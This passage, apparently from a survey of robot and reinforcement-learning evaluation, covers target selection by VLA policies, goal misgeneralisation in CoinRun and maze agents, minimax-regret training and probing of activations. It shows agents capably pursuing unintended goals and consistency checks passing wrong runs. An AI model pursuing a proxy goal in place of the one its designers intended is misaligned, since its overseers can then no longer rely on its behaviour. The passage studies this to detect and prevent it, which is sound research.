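| Ordered from the left | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The agent brought the gripper to the right object in all 80 episodes, so the remaining errors came after the handover. In some runs, DM0.5 evidently left the object in front of its gripper and moved a different one first. Better target selection doesn't explain all of the improvement, because starting beside the target also shortens the reach. Still, the improvement is good evidence that much of the failure came from choosing the wrong target, at least for this policy.

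Li and colleagues tried to amplify the instruction's effect on DM0.5 in the three-colour scene, using the kind of guidance that had helped on LIBERO-CF. This did not work at any of three strengths, and each time DM0.5 followed every instruction in 0 of 10 states. The test of first movements suggests why, since amplifying the difference an instruction makes is little use if that difference doesn't point towards the named block.

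### Checking the predicted video

With world action models, an evaluator can also look for the error in the video the model generates. Motus generates eight frames of future video together with its next 16 movement commands, so an evaluator can check which object the robot is approaching in the video before it touches anything.

Li and colleagues did this in the three-colour scene. They ran 80 trials, combining 20 starting arrangements, two layouts (the original and one with red and blue exchanged) and two instructions (red and blue). An image-processing rule located the gripper and the blocks in the last predicted frame from the head camera, and identified the block nearest the gripper if it was clearly nearer than the others. Li and colleagues then compared this block with the one the gripper first touched. The first touch always happened after the predicted frames had ended.

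The rule identified a target in 77 of the 80 videos. In all 77, the target matched the block that Motus later touched, and in 46 of them that block was the wrong one.

This rules out the possibility that Motus predicted the right outcome but executed the movement badly. It also shows that agreement between a model's forecast and its actions is no evidence that either is correct, since a check for consistency alone would have passed all 46 wrong runs. But the match doesn't establish that the video controls the arm, because the network generates both together and a shared error could produce the same match. A later section covers an attempt to change Motus's movements by editing its internal forecast. Li and colleagues reviewed the video labels themselves, without independent or blinded labelling.

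Motus succeeded in 40% of these 80 runs, slightly more than the one in three expected from random choice among three blocks. But it touched the right block under both instructions in only 1 of 40 pairs. About 4 of 40 would be expected from random choice, since (1/3)² is one in nine, and π0.5 did so in 29 of 40.

### Why another benchmark found the opposite

Fang and colleagues concluded from INT-ACT that VLAs mostly identify what to do but fail to carry it out, which seems to contradict ManipScope. The two headline figures are nearly identical but not directly comparable, because π0 approached the right object in 84.5% of all INT-ACT episodes, while the robots displaced a distractor in 84.6% of ManipScope's failures alone. The two tests also differ in nearly every other respect.

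| | INT-ACT | ManipScope's selection scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Usually the object to move and its destination | Two to four candidates, some differing only in colour, size or position |
| Training data | BridgeV2, a large and varied set of demonstrations | RoboTwin 2.0, whose block tasks have one fixed goal each |
| Event that counts as choosing | The gripper comes within 5 cm of the right object at any time | A candidate moves 5 cm, or the gripper grasps it |
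| Requests for the other objects | No | Yes, under target reassignment |

A policy can approach an object even when the instruction doesn't specify which one. In *InstructMove* (2026), π0.5 received an instruction that described the target only as "object". It reached some object in all 100 scenes and lifted one in 66.

INT-ACT's six scenes with distractors are a fairer comparison. Its four VLAs moved a wrong object in 50% to 78% of episodes in the orange-juice scene, but in at most about 4% in the other five. Those five results are encouraging, but INT-ACT never instructed the models to move the distractor in the same scene, so a policy that simply picked carrots over whatever lay beside them would have done just as well.

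ManipScope shows both wrong choices and poor execution. When the target was the smaller block, which the policies prefer anyway, they moved no distractor in 68% of failures. These were failures to grasp or to act, much like those Fang and colleagues describe. When the target was the block on the plate, the policies moved a distractor in 94% of failures. The balance between wrong choices and poor execution therefore depends partly on how often the target is the object the policy already prefers.

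Neither result is therefore a general rate for VLAs. The difference in training data may matter as much as the difference in scenes. Running target reassignment on policies trained on BridgeV2 would test this, but nobody has done so. Both studies also used only simulation.

### Misreading the scene or disregarding the instruction

A robot that grasps the red block when asked for the blue one may have failed to recognise which block is blue, or it may have recognised it and taken the red one anyway. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't distinguish between these two cases. A network fine-tuned on robot data may no longer be able to tell the colours apart, even though they were easy to distinguish and the GPT-6 agent had no trouble with them.

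A third possibility, which RoboFollow's swapped layouts suggested, is that the instruction only selects a memorised movement. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) argues that this happens in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.

Li and colleagues found something like this when they ran target reassignment on LIBERO's Object suite, using versions of π0.5 and StarVLA trained on LIBERO. In the training data for this suite, the target always sits in one of two places. When the instruction named the object in the other place, both policies moved that object first in at least 99% of runs. When it named an object anywhere else, π0.5 moved that object first in 49 of 400 runs and StarVLA in none. In most of these runs (295 for π0.5 and 391 for StarVLA), the policy went to the place where the named object had been in its own training task. All-k correctness was again close to zero, at 3% and 0%, but the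 policies had no fixed favourite, since the instruction determined which location they went to.

Results on this suite evidently depend on which object the new instruction names. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) describes an earlier study that also replaced the object's name. In that study, four policies, including π0.5, still pursued the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials.

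The two kinds of failure call for different training data. Li and colleagues suggest breaking a fixed preference with demonstrations in which the instruction determines which object the robot handles first, and each object comes first in some of them. Those demonstrations alone wouldn't stop a policy from memorising one movement per instruction. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* therefore proposes keeping the instruction fixed while varying the scene, so that the same words require different movements.

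## Inferring the goal of an agent that receives no instruction

In target reassignment, an evaluator names a different block and checks whether the robot's choice changes accordingly. Agents trained by *reinforcement learning* often receive no instruction that the evaluator could change. They learn by trial and error from a reward, a number the training program gives them for certain events, and nobody tells them what the reward is meant to encourage. The evaluator therefore has to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour and compare it with the goal the designer intended.

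### Goal-seeking agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralisation using two reward functions. The *intended objective*, R, is the reward used in training. The *behavioural objective*, R′, is the reward the agent appears to maximise. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the environment changes and the agent still acts capably but appears to maximise R′, and so earns little of R.

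A broken agent also earns little reward, so the definition needs a test for "still acts capably". The test comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, who distinguish two ways of describing a system. We can describe it as a goal-seeking agent, by what it maximises, or as a *device*, by a direct rule such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". For a recorded run τ, the evaluator calculates how probable the run is under each description:

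p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

The first sum runs over all the candidate reward functions R. The prior η_agt(R) is how likely the evaluator considers R before seeing the run, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would produce it. The second sum does the same for every candidate device d. Each sum is called a *mixture*. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its runs there. The same quantities also show which goal is the most likely:

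η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

The definition doesn't specify how low the reward must be. One possible threshold comes from *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which defines performance as detrimental if it is worse than deploying no agent. Shah and colleagues' agent, which followed a bad partner through the coloured spheres, did worse than no agent would have. The agent that ran past the coin did not, because it still bumped into some coins on its way. Its reward is low only compared with that of an agent that goes for the coin.

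### Choosing the mixtures

Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a 20 × 20 grid. They scripted the runs to represent four kinds of behaviour instead of recording trained agents. A smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of a goal-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
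| Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Random moves, unless they lead onto a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The test gives the intended answers, including for the goal misgeneralisation case in the second row, but those answers depend on what the mixtures contain. Each candidate reward is given for reaching one particular square, and all squares are equally likely. A goal-seeking agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A device's only inputs are its last move and the kind of square ahead, so it cannot determine its position on the grid.

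Changing the list of candidate goals can reverse the conclusion about whether a system is a goal-seeking agent. Suppose a system moves ten times in the same direction across open floor, and these moves are ideal for one candidate goal and plainly wrong for the rest. A system pursuing that goal makes ten best moves with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over ε. With four equally likely goals, p_agt is therefore about 1/44. A device that picks among four directions with fixed but unknown probabilities repeats one given direction ten times with an average probability of 1/286. If both descriptions start out equally likely, the probability that the system is a goal-seeking agent is 87%. With 400 candidate goals, one per square, p_agt drops to about 1/4,400 and the probability that the system is an agent drops to 6%, although the path is the same.

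Orseau and colleagues show a similar reversal with a path that heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. Its −log probability was 64.5 for devices and 92.1 for agents with a fixed goal, so the path looked more like a device's. When they allowed agents to switch goals, the figure for agents fell to 30.3. The test works only because the evaluator keeps the devices simple. Orseau and colleagues point out that if every computer program counted as a device, some devices would plan towards goals, and the device mixture could never do much worse than the agent mixture.

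Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors are hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For the video games that made their paper well known, they argued from the agents' behaviour instead of computing the mixtures.

### The coin, the wall and the right-hand side

In CoinRun, the video game from the first section, the agent kept running to the far right after the coin had been moved. A computer generates the levels, and the agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin always against the end wall, then tested it with the coin in a random accessible place.

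They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. They counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that reached the end without the coin. Since an agent running right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, they also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see coins would miss them. Even the agent that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it less often than that, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

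Running to the end still fits at least two goals, moving right and reaching the wall. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Training also involved a second network, the *critic*, which estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. Although the two networks trained together on the same reward, they learned different substitutes for it.

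In training, the coin was always by the wall on the right-hand side. Moving the coin tests whether the agent is pursuing the coin or its usual location, and making the wall permeable tests whether the agent is heading for the wall or just moving right. Each test rules out goals that would have led to different behavior, but it can't distinguish between goals that would have led to the same behavior. After both tests, the agent's goal could equally be to move right or to get as far as possible from where it started.

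Langosco and colleagues, following Amin and Singh, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's goal. One kind can never be resolved, because doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. An observer can resolve the other kind by finding a situation in which the candidate goals call for different actions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an observer who designs the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal this way, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent maximises its reward and generalises perfectly.

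A test that separates two possible goals can still lead us to misdescribe what the agent pursues. In the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests a preference for yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version and ran over 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents detect the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that which channel is arbitrary. Repeating the training with a different random seed could change the preference, so a test on one agent doesn't tell us what the next will pursue, even if its training is otherwise identical.

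### Keeping two goals in play

If the training data fit two goals, an agent could learn both and find out later which one was meant. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) describe such an agent in *CoinRun*. It trained on the usual levels, then explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without any reward. A proprietary algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, which turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand side and getting the coin. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For another version, a person chose the correct candidate after seeing one typical image for each. The agent then trained further on levels with the coin moved, using that candidate as its reward.

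The table gives the share of 50,000 test levels in which each policy got the coin.

| Policy | Got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Average of the two candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Candidate picked by a person | 71.70% |

A single choice by a person clearly helped, though part of the gain may come from the agent's extra practice on the test levels. The paper doesn't report a score for an agent trained on the true reward with randomly placed coins, so we can't say how much of the problem remains.

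The policy in the first row, which ignores its observations and only ever moves or jumps to the right, got the coin nearly as often as the trained agent. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.6-point difference comes from the trained agent avoiding monsters and lava. Without this comparison, the trained agent's 59% might have looked like a moderate interest in coins.

It also raises the question of whether the CoinRun agent had a goal at all. "Keep going right and jump over whatever is in the way" is a rule a simple device could follow. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a system that moves along walls. Their calculation strongly favours treating it as a device over treating it as an agent that wants to avoid walls (20.1 against 45.6). A similar calculation might well classify the CoinRun agent as a device, in which case the best-known example of goal misgeneralisation would not meet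 the formal definition.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is less open to this objection. They trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Every maze was different, so the agent had to find a new route each time, which it could not have done with a short list of reactions.

### Training on the levels that separate the goals

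*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share of separating levels may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes, and finding it is worth 1. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that ends within 0.01 of the best possible average may well end at this policy. More generally, the paper's first theorem shows that if the share of separating levels is no larger than the tolerated shortfall, some policy that passes as good enough in training fully pursues the wrong goal afterwards. Rare levels are diluted in the average, as rare steps are in behaviour cloning.

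Their remedy replaces the average with *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward in a level θ and what the policy π gets there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary picks the levels with the most regret, and training minimises regret on those levels. If the policy always goes to the corner, the adversary picks only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the regret is close to 1. By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the best result against such an adversary is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of these levels.

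Real adversaries are imperfect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that store the levels with the highest estimated regret and keep training on them. In the mazes with cheese in the corner, ordinary training on random levels needed about 10% separating levels to learn the right goal, while all the regret-based methods learned it with 1%. In another set of mazes, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, ordinary training also succeeded with 1%. Together with the 2% in CoinRun, these results suggest no general answer to how much variation is enough.

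The best method also edited its stored levels and used the true maximum reward for each. It remained robust in every environment down to the smallest share of separating levels tested, 0.001%. With no separating levels, it could succeed only if its edits created some.

In the third environment, the maximum reward is unknown. The agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. In Langosco and colleagues' version, an agent trained with twice as many chests as keys still collected every key when half of them were useless. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests and tested on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. Their methods estimated the maximum as the highest reward the agent had ever achieved in each level. When chests are scarce, an agent that pursues keys rarely gets a high reward by luck, so the estimate was too low and the methods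 underestimated regret. The adversary therefore passed over the levels with few chests, and the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training.

The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the separating levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that designers may have specified the reward badly in exactly these rare cases.

### Predicting which goal training will produce

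Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict an agent's goal from its training history. They trained 108 agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and the others trained on one goal and then a second. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and counted how often it reached each object first in 100 episodes per pair.

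Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent, but they mostly were. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the favourite in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Agents' choices generally depended more on shape than colour, unlike those of the agent that preferred the yellow gem. After training on a second goal, agents also kept some preference for features of the first.

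Brown and Young's prediction method, *latent policy gradients*, simulates training with ten numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. In the simplest version, each feature, such as red or cross, has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed level, about 1.4 in Brown and Young's fit.

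Suppose an agent trains on a red cross and then on a red plus, and all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn. After the first stage, red and cross are worth 0.7 each. The red plus is already worth 0.7 because it is red, so the second stage has to add only another 0.7, split between red and plus.

| Feature | After the red cross | After the red plus as well | If trained only on the red plus |
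|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Plus | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

This reproduces three effects that Brown and Young measured. The old shape keeps its value, the shared colour gains value, and the new shape gains only half as much as it would have without the first stage. In this idealised case, the agent would prefer the red cross (1.75) to the red plus (1.40) that it had just trained on. A similar effect occurs in animal learning, where an established cue can block learning about a new one.

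The full method also estimates how quickly agents learn each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. It has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all the agents. Brown and Young fitted them to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distractor in the maze, and the method predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs with a clear favourite. When they excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figure was 79%. On the first measure, a version given only the last training stage scored 77%, and a version given both stages but not their order scored 87%. Order therefore matters much less overall than the red cross example suggests.

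A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages much better than chance. But all the agents used the same small network and the same kind of maze, and each training history was run with only one random seed. Given how much seeds affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, some of the apparent effect of training history may be due to the choice of seed.

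### Whether a goal is more than a description

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score for it shows only how well some formal model fits the system. In their example of a mouse in a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering is optimal for a cheese-seeker. It is also unclear how specifically to state a goal, since a mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry.

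Orseau and colleagues accept much of this. They say their probability is subjective and depends on the observer's prior knowledge. They call a thermostat a borderline case, because "keep the temperature near the setting" and "heat when it is too cold" are about equally simple. A network that plays the board game Go without looking ahead only reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its parameters.

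For an evaluator, though, a description of the goal is useful if it predicts what the agent does next. "Moves right" and "goes to the wall" fitted the same runs until the wall became permeable, and then only one of them was correct, regardless of who was observing. How finely to state the goal is also partly a practical question. An evaluator who cares whether the mouse wants this particular piece of cheese can test that by swapping it for another, but distinctions that nobody tests remain open. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well past behaviour can predict an agent's actions in new environments, even if a model of the world guides the agent.

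A description of an agent's goal can also be partly right. Arghal and colleagues asked a language model to move to a goal square on a grid that also contained a key with no use. It reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. "It is going to the goal square" predicts nearly everything the model did, but leaves out a slight attraction to keys that predicts most of its mistakes.

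### What carries over to robots trained by imitation

The reasoning behind the coin and wall tests applies to any policy, whether it was trained with rewards or demonstrations. Counterfactual instructions use the same reasoning, because they name a different goal from the one a policy would infer from the scene alone. Brown and Young's paired choices should also work on a robot. An evaluator could blank the instruction, put two objects on the table and count how often the robot takes each one. The counts would give each object a score and reveal preferences, such as one for the smallest block. A policy that uses no camera images, like the one that only moved right, would be an easy baseline to run on robot benchmarks where the target is usually in the same place.

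The formal definition is harder to apply. Behaviour cloning involves no reward, so the evaluator has to supply a success function to define low reward. The definition also doesn't apply when cloned policies lose their skill in unfamiliar scenes, as they often do. Even a skilled reach can be ambiguous. When a robot goes to the place where the salad dressing used to be, a mixture that includes locations among its goals would classify the robot as a goal-seeking agent, but one that includes memorised movements among its devices might classify it as a device.

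Minimax regret training needs a reward and many practice episodes, usually in simulation. A cloned policy needs a new demonstration for every new scene. An engineer could still apply the idea by recording demonstrations in the scenes where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible performance, but the theorem doesn't cover a policy trained to minimise prediction error.

Latent policy gradients don't carry over directly either, because they simulate training on a reward. The persistence of early goals may matter more for robots. Many VLAs are pretrained on web data, then trained on a large robot dataset, then fine-tuned on a few tasks. If early preferences survive later training, as they did in the mazes, a robot's preference for an object could come from a dataset that the engineer fine-tuning it has never looked at.

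## Finding the chosen target in a model's internal representations

The behavioural tests by Li and colleagues could not show whether a policy that took the wrong block had misidentified the right one or disregarded it. Researchers with access to the network can try to tell which happened by examining the numbers the network computes between the instruction and the action.

The network splits each image into patches and each instruction into words or parts of words. It represents every piece, or token, as a list of numbers called *activations*. Each layer updates these lists, partly by mixing information between tokens, and the last layers turn them into a movement.

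### Reading activations and changing them

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. The researcher runs the policy on inputs where the property is known to be present or absent, records the activations x at one layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w · x + b is positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent. Training the probe doesn't change the policy. The researcher then tests the probe on recordings not used for fitting. High accuracy shows that a linear classifier can read the property from the activations, but it doesn't show that the policy uses that information.

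Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first, x₁, depends only on the scene. The second, x₂, is 1 if the instruction names the left bowl and −1 if it names the right one. The later layers move the arm left whenever x₁ is positive and never use x₂. A probe can then read the named bowl from x₂ perfectly, even though changing the instruction has no effect on which bowl the arm moves to.

An *activation intervention* tests for influence directly. The researcher overwrites or adds to some activations while the policy is running, and the remaining layers compute from the altered values. In the example, multiplying x₂ by 100 would do nothing, while reversing the sign of x₁ would send the arm to the other side.

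### Probing the words of the instruction

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the instructed target in the internal representations of policies that rarely pursued it. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world action models, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, on LIBERO's Object suite, with the instructions changed to name a different object in the scene. The four policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in at most 13%. The two VLAs behaved similarly on a real robot.

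Jiang and colleagues probed only the two VLAs. They paired each of ten scenes with six instructions of the form "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", averaged the activations of each instruction's words, and trained a probe to identify the named object. The probe's accuracy was close to 100% both before and after fine-tuning on robot data.

This shows that the network retains the object's name, but it is weak evidence of anything more. The instructions differ only in that name, and each of the ten names appears with six different scenes, so a probe can succeed by recognising a word such as "milk", even if the network hasn't connected the word with the carton on the table.

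Jiang and colleagues then estimated how much the instruction contributes to the movement. The part of these models that generates actions gathers information from the other tokens through *attention*. They added up the vectors that each token passed on, took the length of each total, and calculated the instruction's share.

| Instruction's share | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
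| π0.5 | 25.6–27.9% | about 1.7% | 9.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 18.5–23.4% | about 12% | 13.5% |

The instruction can have a large influence even when its share is small, because one word can determine which object to take, while the movement needs constant detail from the cameras. The instruction may also change the image tokens before the action part reads them, and this measure attributes that effect to the images.

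Jiang and colleagues' behavioural results suggest that the instruction's measured share is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depends on the instruction. When they replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5 lost about a third of its successes on both LIBERO's Object suite (from 98.2% to 64.9%) and RoboTwin's standard setting (from 72.8% to 48.9%). Yet the share was about 15 times larger on LIBERO.

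Jiang and colleagues also found that before fine-tuning, π0.5's averaged activations for the instruction clustered by target, but afterwards those in the middle layers clustered mainly by scene. The target could still be read from the activations, but it accounted for less of their variation. We would expect this of a policy that has come to rely on the scene, though Jiang and colleagues say it doesn't establish a cause.

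### Accurate probes that read something else

A probe can also be accurate because it has learned something that merely accompanies the property of interest. In *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy Can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of SmolVLA and OpenVLA to estimate how far a drawer was open. On ordinary runs of the task, the average error was 5.6 mm for SmolVLA and 3.9 mm for OpenVLA.

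They then held the robot's pose fixed and set the drawer to six positions spanning 160 mm. For each pose, they calculated

g = (change in the estimate) / (actual change)

between the two end positions, and averaged the results over four poses. A perfect probe would score 1, and one that didn't respond to the drawer at all would score 0. The averages were 0.18 for SmolVLA and 0.15 for OpenVLA, so a drawer that had moved 160 mm changed the estimate by only 29 mm and 24 mm. For the angle of a faucet, the averages were 0.02 and 0.05.

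The probes probably responded weakly to the drawer because an arm pulling a drawer open moves along with it. Kim and colleagues confirmed that the time and the robot's pose could accurately predict the drawer's position on ordinary runs. They don't claim that the probes relied on this information, and the response may also have been weak partly because the images combined poses and drawer positions in unfamiliar ways. Training a probe on 36 controlled images instead of 36 ordinary ones made it respond better to the drawer but less accurate on ordinary runs.

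The pattern also appeared with vision networks outside VLAs, but not when a mug could be placed anywhere. In that case, the probe was already off by 128 mm on ordinary runs, so it did not have the high accuracy that could have been misleading.

The same thing could happen to a probe for the chosen object. If every recording asks for the black bowl, a probe for "the instructed object" can learn to detect black bowls instead. A sound test has to keep the image fixed and change the instruction.

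### Copying one task's activations into another

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found a similar gap between what probes can decode and what robots do. In all five VLAs they studied, a probe on the late layers distinguished different kinds of instruction with over 99% accuracy. But when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it still did it in 29 of 30 trials.

To find out what the activations do, they recorded them while π0.5 successfully completed a task, A. They then ran π0.5 in the scene of a different task, B, with B's instruction. At every step, they replaced the activations of its action tokens in two layers with those from the same step of A. If these activations represented a goal such as "the soup", the rest of the network might direct the arm to the soup wherever it was. If the activations represented a movement, the arm would repeat its path from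 A.

π0.5 repeated the path for task A. Across 1,968 episodes, its actions were closer to those recorded for task A than to those recorded for task B 99.6% of the time, excluding near-ties, and it completed task B in only 2.6% of episodes. The same measure was much lower for GR00T N1.5 (57.0%) and SmolVLA (52.1%). It was 99.8% for X-VLA, but only after excluding 60% of that model's steps as near-ties.

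Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a physical arm. When they injected activations from block stacking, the arm stacked blocks in 26 of 26 trials, although it had been instructed to put a plush toy in a bowl. When they injected activations from the plush toy task and instructed the arm to stack blocks, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. The arm did the task it wasn't instructed to do in 0 of 49 trials without injection and in 1 of 48 with random activations of the same size.

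They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position during the recording. In all 50 trials with injection, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there, whether or not there was anything to grasp.

Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies run motor programs tied to fixed coordinates, and that this is why small changes in layout make them fail. I draw a narrower conclusion from the experiment.

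The overwritten layers are the last two of the 18 that generate π0.5's movements, which leaves little of the network to adapt the movement to the new scene. Without injection, the same policy went to the object's new position, so the network as a whole was responding to the object, even if its last layers contained only a path.

Other results from the same study suggest that the goal is represented earlier in the model. SmolVLA has one stream of layers for vision and language and another for movement. Injection into the movement stream redirected the arm 78.6% of the time, but injection into the vision-language stream did so only 25.6% of the time and tended to make the arm stall. In four of the five VLAs, editing the vision-language activations at the instruction's position made the policy select the right task without an instruction. Random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. The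 editing result is better evidence of a goal that influences behaviour than the 99.6% figure.

### A prior signal and an instruction signal

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, compared OpenWAM, a world action model that rarely follows new instructions, with a copy that often does. They trained the copy on demonstrations that share a starting image but have different instructions. After 10,000 updates of this training, the copy succeeded in 48% of rollouts on held-out scenes, up from 11%. The probe comparison uses a version trained for 50,000 updates.

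Their probe reads one image patch at a time and has to decide whether it shows the named object or another candidate. Naming the other object swaps the correct answers while the image stays the same, so any probe that picks up nothing from the instruction scores exactly 50% on average. Across all the layers and sites tested, the average accuracy was 51.5% for the original model and 77.5% for the retrained copy. (The probe's scenes came from the copy's training data, which may flatter it.)

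A score of 51.5% is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' near-perfect probes because the two studies examined different models and probed different places in them. The target's name is already in the words of the instruction, but the image patches contain it only if the network has connected the name with an object, which the original OpenWAM had barely done.

Ji and colleagues argue that the named object still carries a weak mark, but a stronger one outweighs it. If B is the object that the policy habitually takes and A is the other one, then in their account the activations of an object's patches are a sum of up to three parts: the object's appearance (v_A or v_B), a *prior signal* P that is always attached to B, and an *instruction signal* I that is attached to whichever object the instruction names.

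Real activations have 3,072 numbers per patch, but one is enough to show the idea. Let v_A = 5, v_B = 4, P = 3 and I = 1.

| Instruction | Patches showing A | Patches showing B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick up A" | v_A + I = 6 | v_B + P = 7 | Δ_A = −1 |
| "Pick up B" | v_A = 5 | v_B + P + I = 8 | Δ_B = −3 |

If the later layers select the object with the larger number, the arm takes B both times. The instruction changes the numbers, but not enough to change which one is larger.

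Running both instructions on the same image is enough to recover I, because everything that doesn't depend on the instruction cancels:

I = (Δ_A − Δ_B) / 2 = (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1

The average of the two differences gives what is left:

U = (Δ_A + Δ_B) / 2 = (v_A − v_B) − P = −2

P itself can't be recovered, because it never leaves B and so can't be told apart from B's appearance.

The account suggests two ways to make the policy take A. The first strengthens the instruction signal by adding αI to A's patches. In the example, α = 2 raises A from 6 to 8, above B's 7. The second shifts the prior towards A by subtracting β times a unit vector from A's patches and adding the same amount to B's. The unit vector points in the average direction of U across scenes. U is negative in the example, so β = 1 raises A to 7 and lowers B to 6.

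Ji and colleagues tried both at one layer of the original OpenWAM, without retraining it, on 132 LIBERO-CF scenes with two candidate objects.

| Intervention | New task completed |
|---|---|
| None | 5 of 132 (3.8%) |
| Instruction signal strengthened, α = 32 | 70 of 132 (53.0%) |
| Prior shifted, β = 64 | 67 of 132 (50.8%) |

Under the original instructions, the policy still completed the original task in at least 131 of the 132 scenes.

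These large effects show that changes along both directions can redirect the arm. They are less conclusive about what happens without the edits. The edits use the simulator's exact outlines of the objects every time the policy plans, so they in effect mark the correct object for the policy. They are also large. With α = 32, the added vector is nearly three times as long as U typically is. Perhaps any strong mark on an object attracts the arm, which is worth checking because two quite different directions both worked. Adding a random vector of the same length would test this. Grant and colleagues ran such a control in their experiments, but Ji and colleagues report none.

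### Training a model to mark the target

The patch probe also led to a training method, *linear-decodability supervision*. Ji and colleagues attach a linear classifier to each of three layers. Each classifier has to mark the area of the first camera image that belongs to the named object or destination. Its errors adjust the policy's own parameters as well as the classifier's, alongside the usual training on demonstrations:

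total loss = action and video loss + 0.25 × marking loss

The marking loss weights the named target at 0.50, the other candidates at 0.45 and the background at 0.05. The researchers discard the classifiers after 1,024 updates. Each marking example needs only a recorded image, an alternative instruction and an outline of the object that instruction names, so nobody has to demonstrate the new task.

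| LIBERO-CF | New task completed, before → after | Old task completed instead, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 5.1% → 65.1% | 80.9% → 11.4% |
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% → 74.6% | 60.5% → 12.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3% → 29.8% | 48.1% → 28.9% |

On LIBERO's original tasks, OpenWAM's success fell from 94.0% to 89.2%, while the other two models changed by less than a point.

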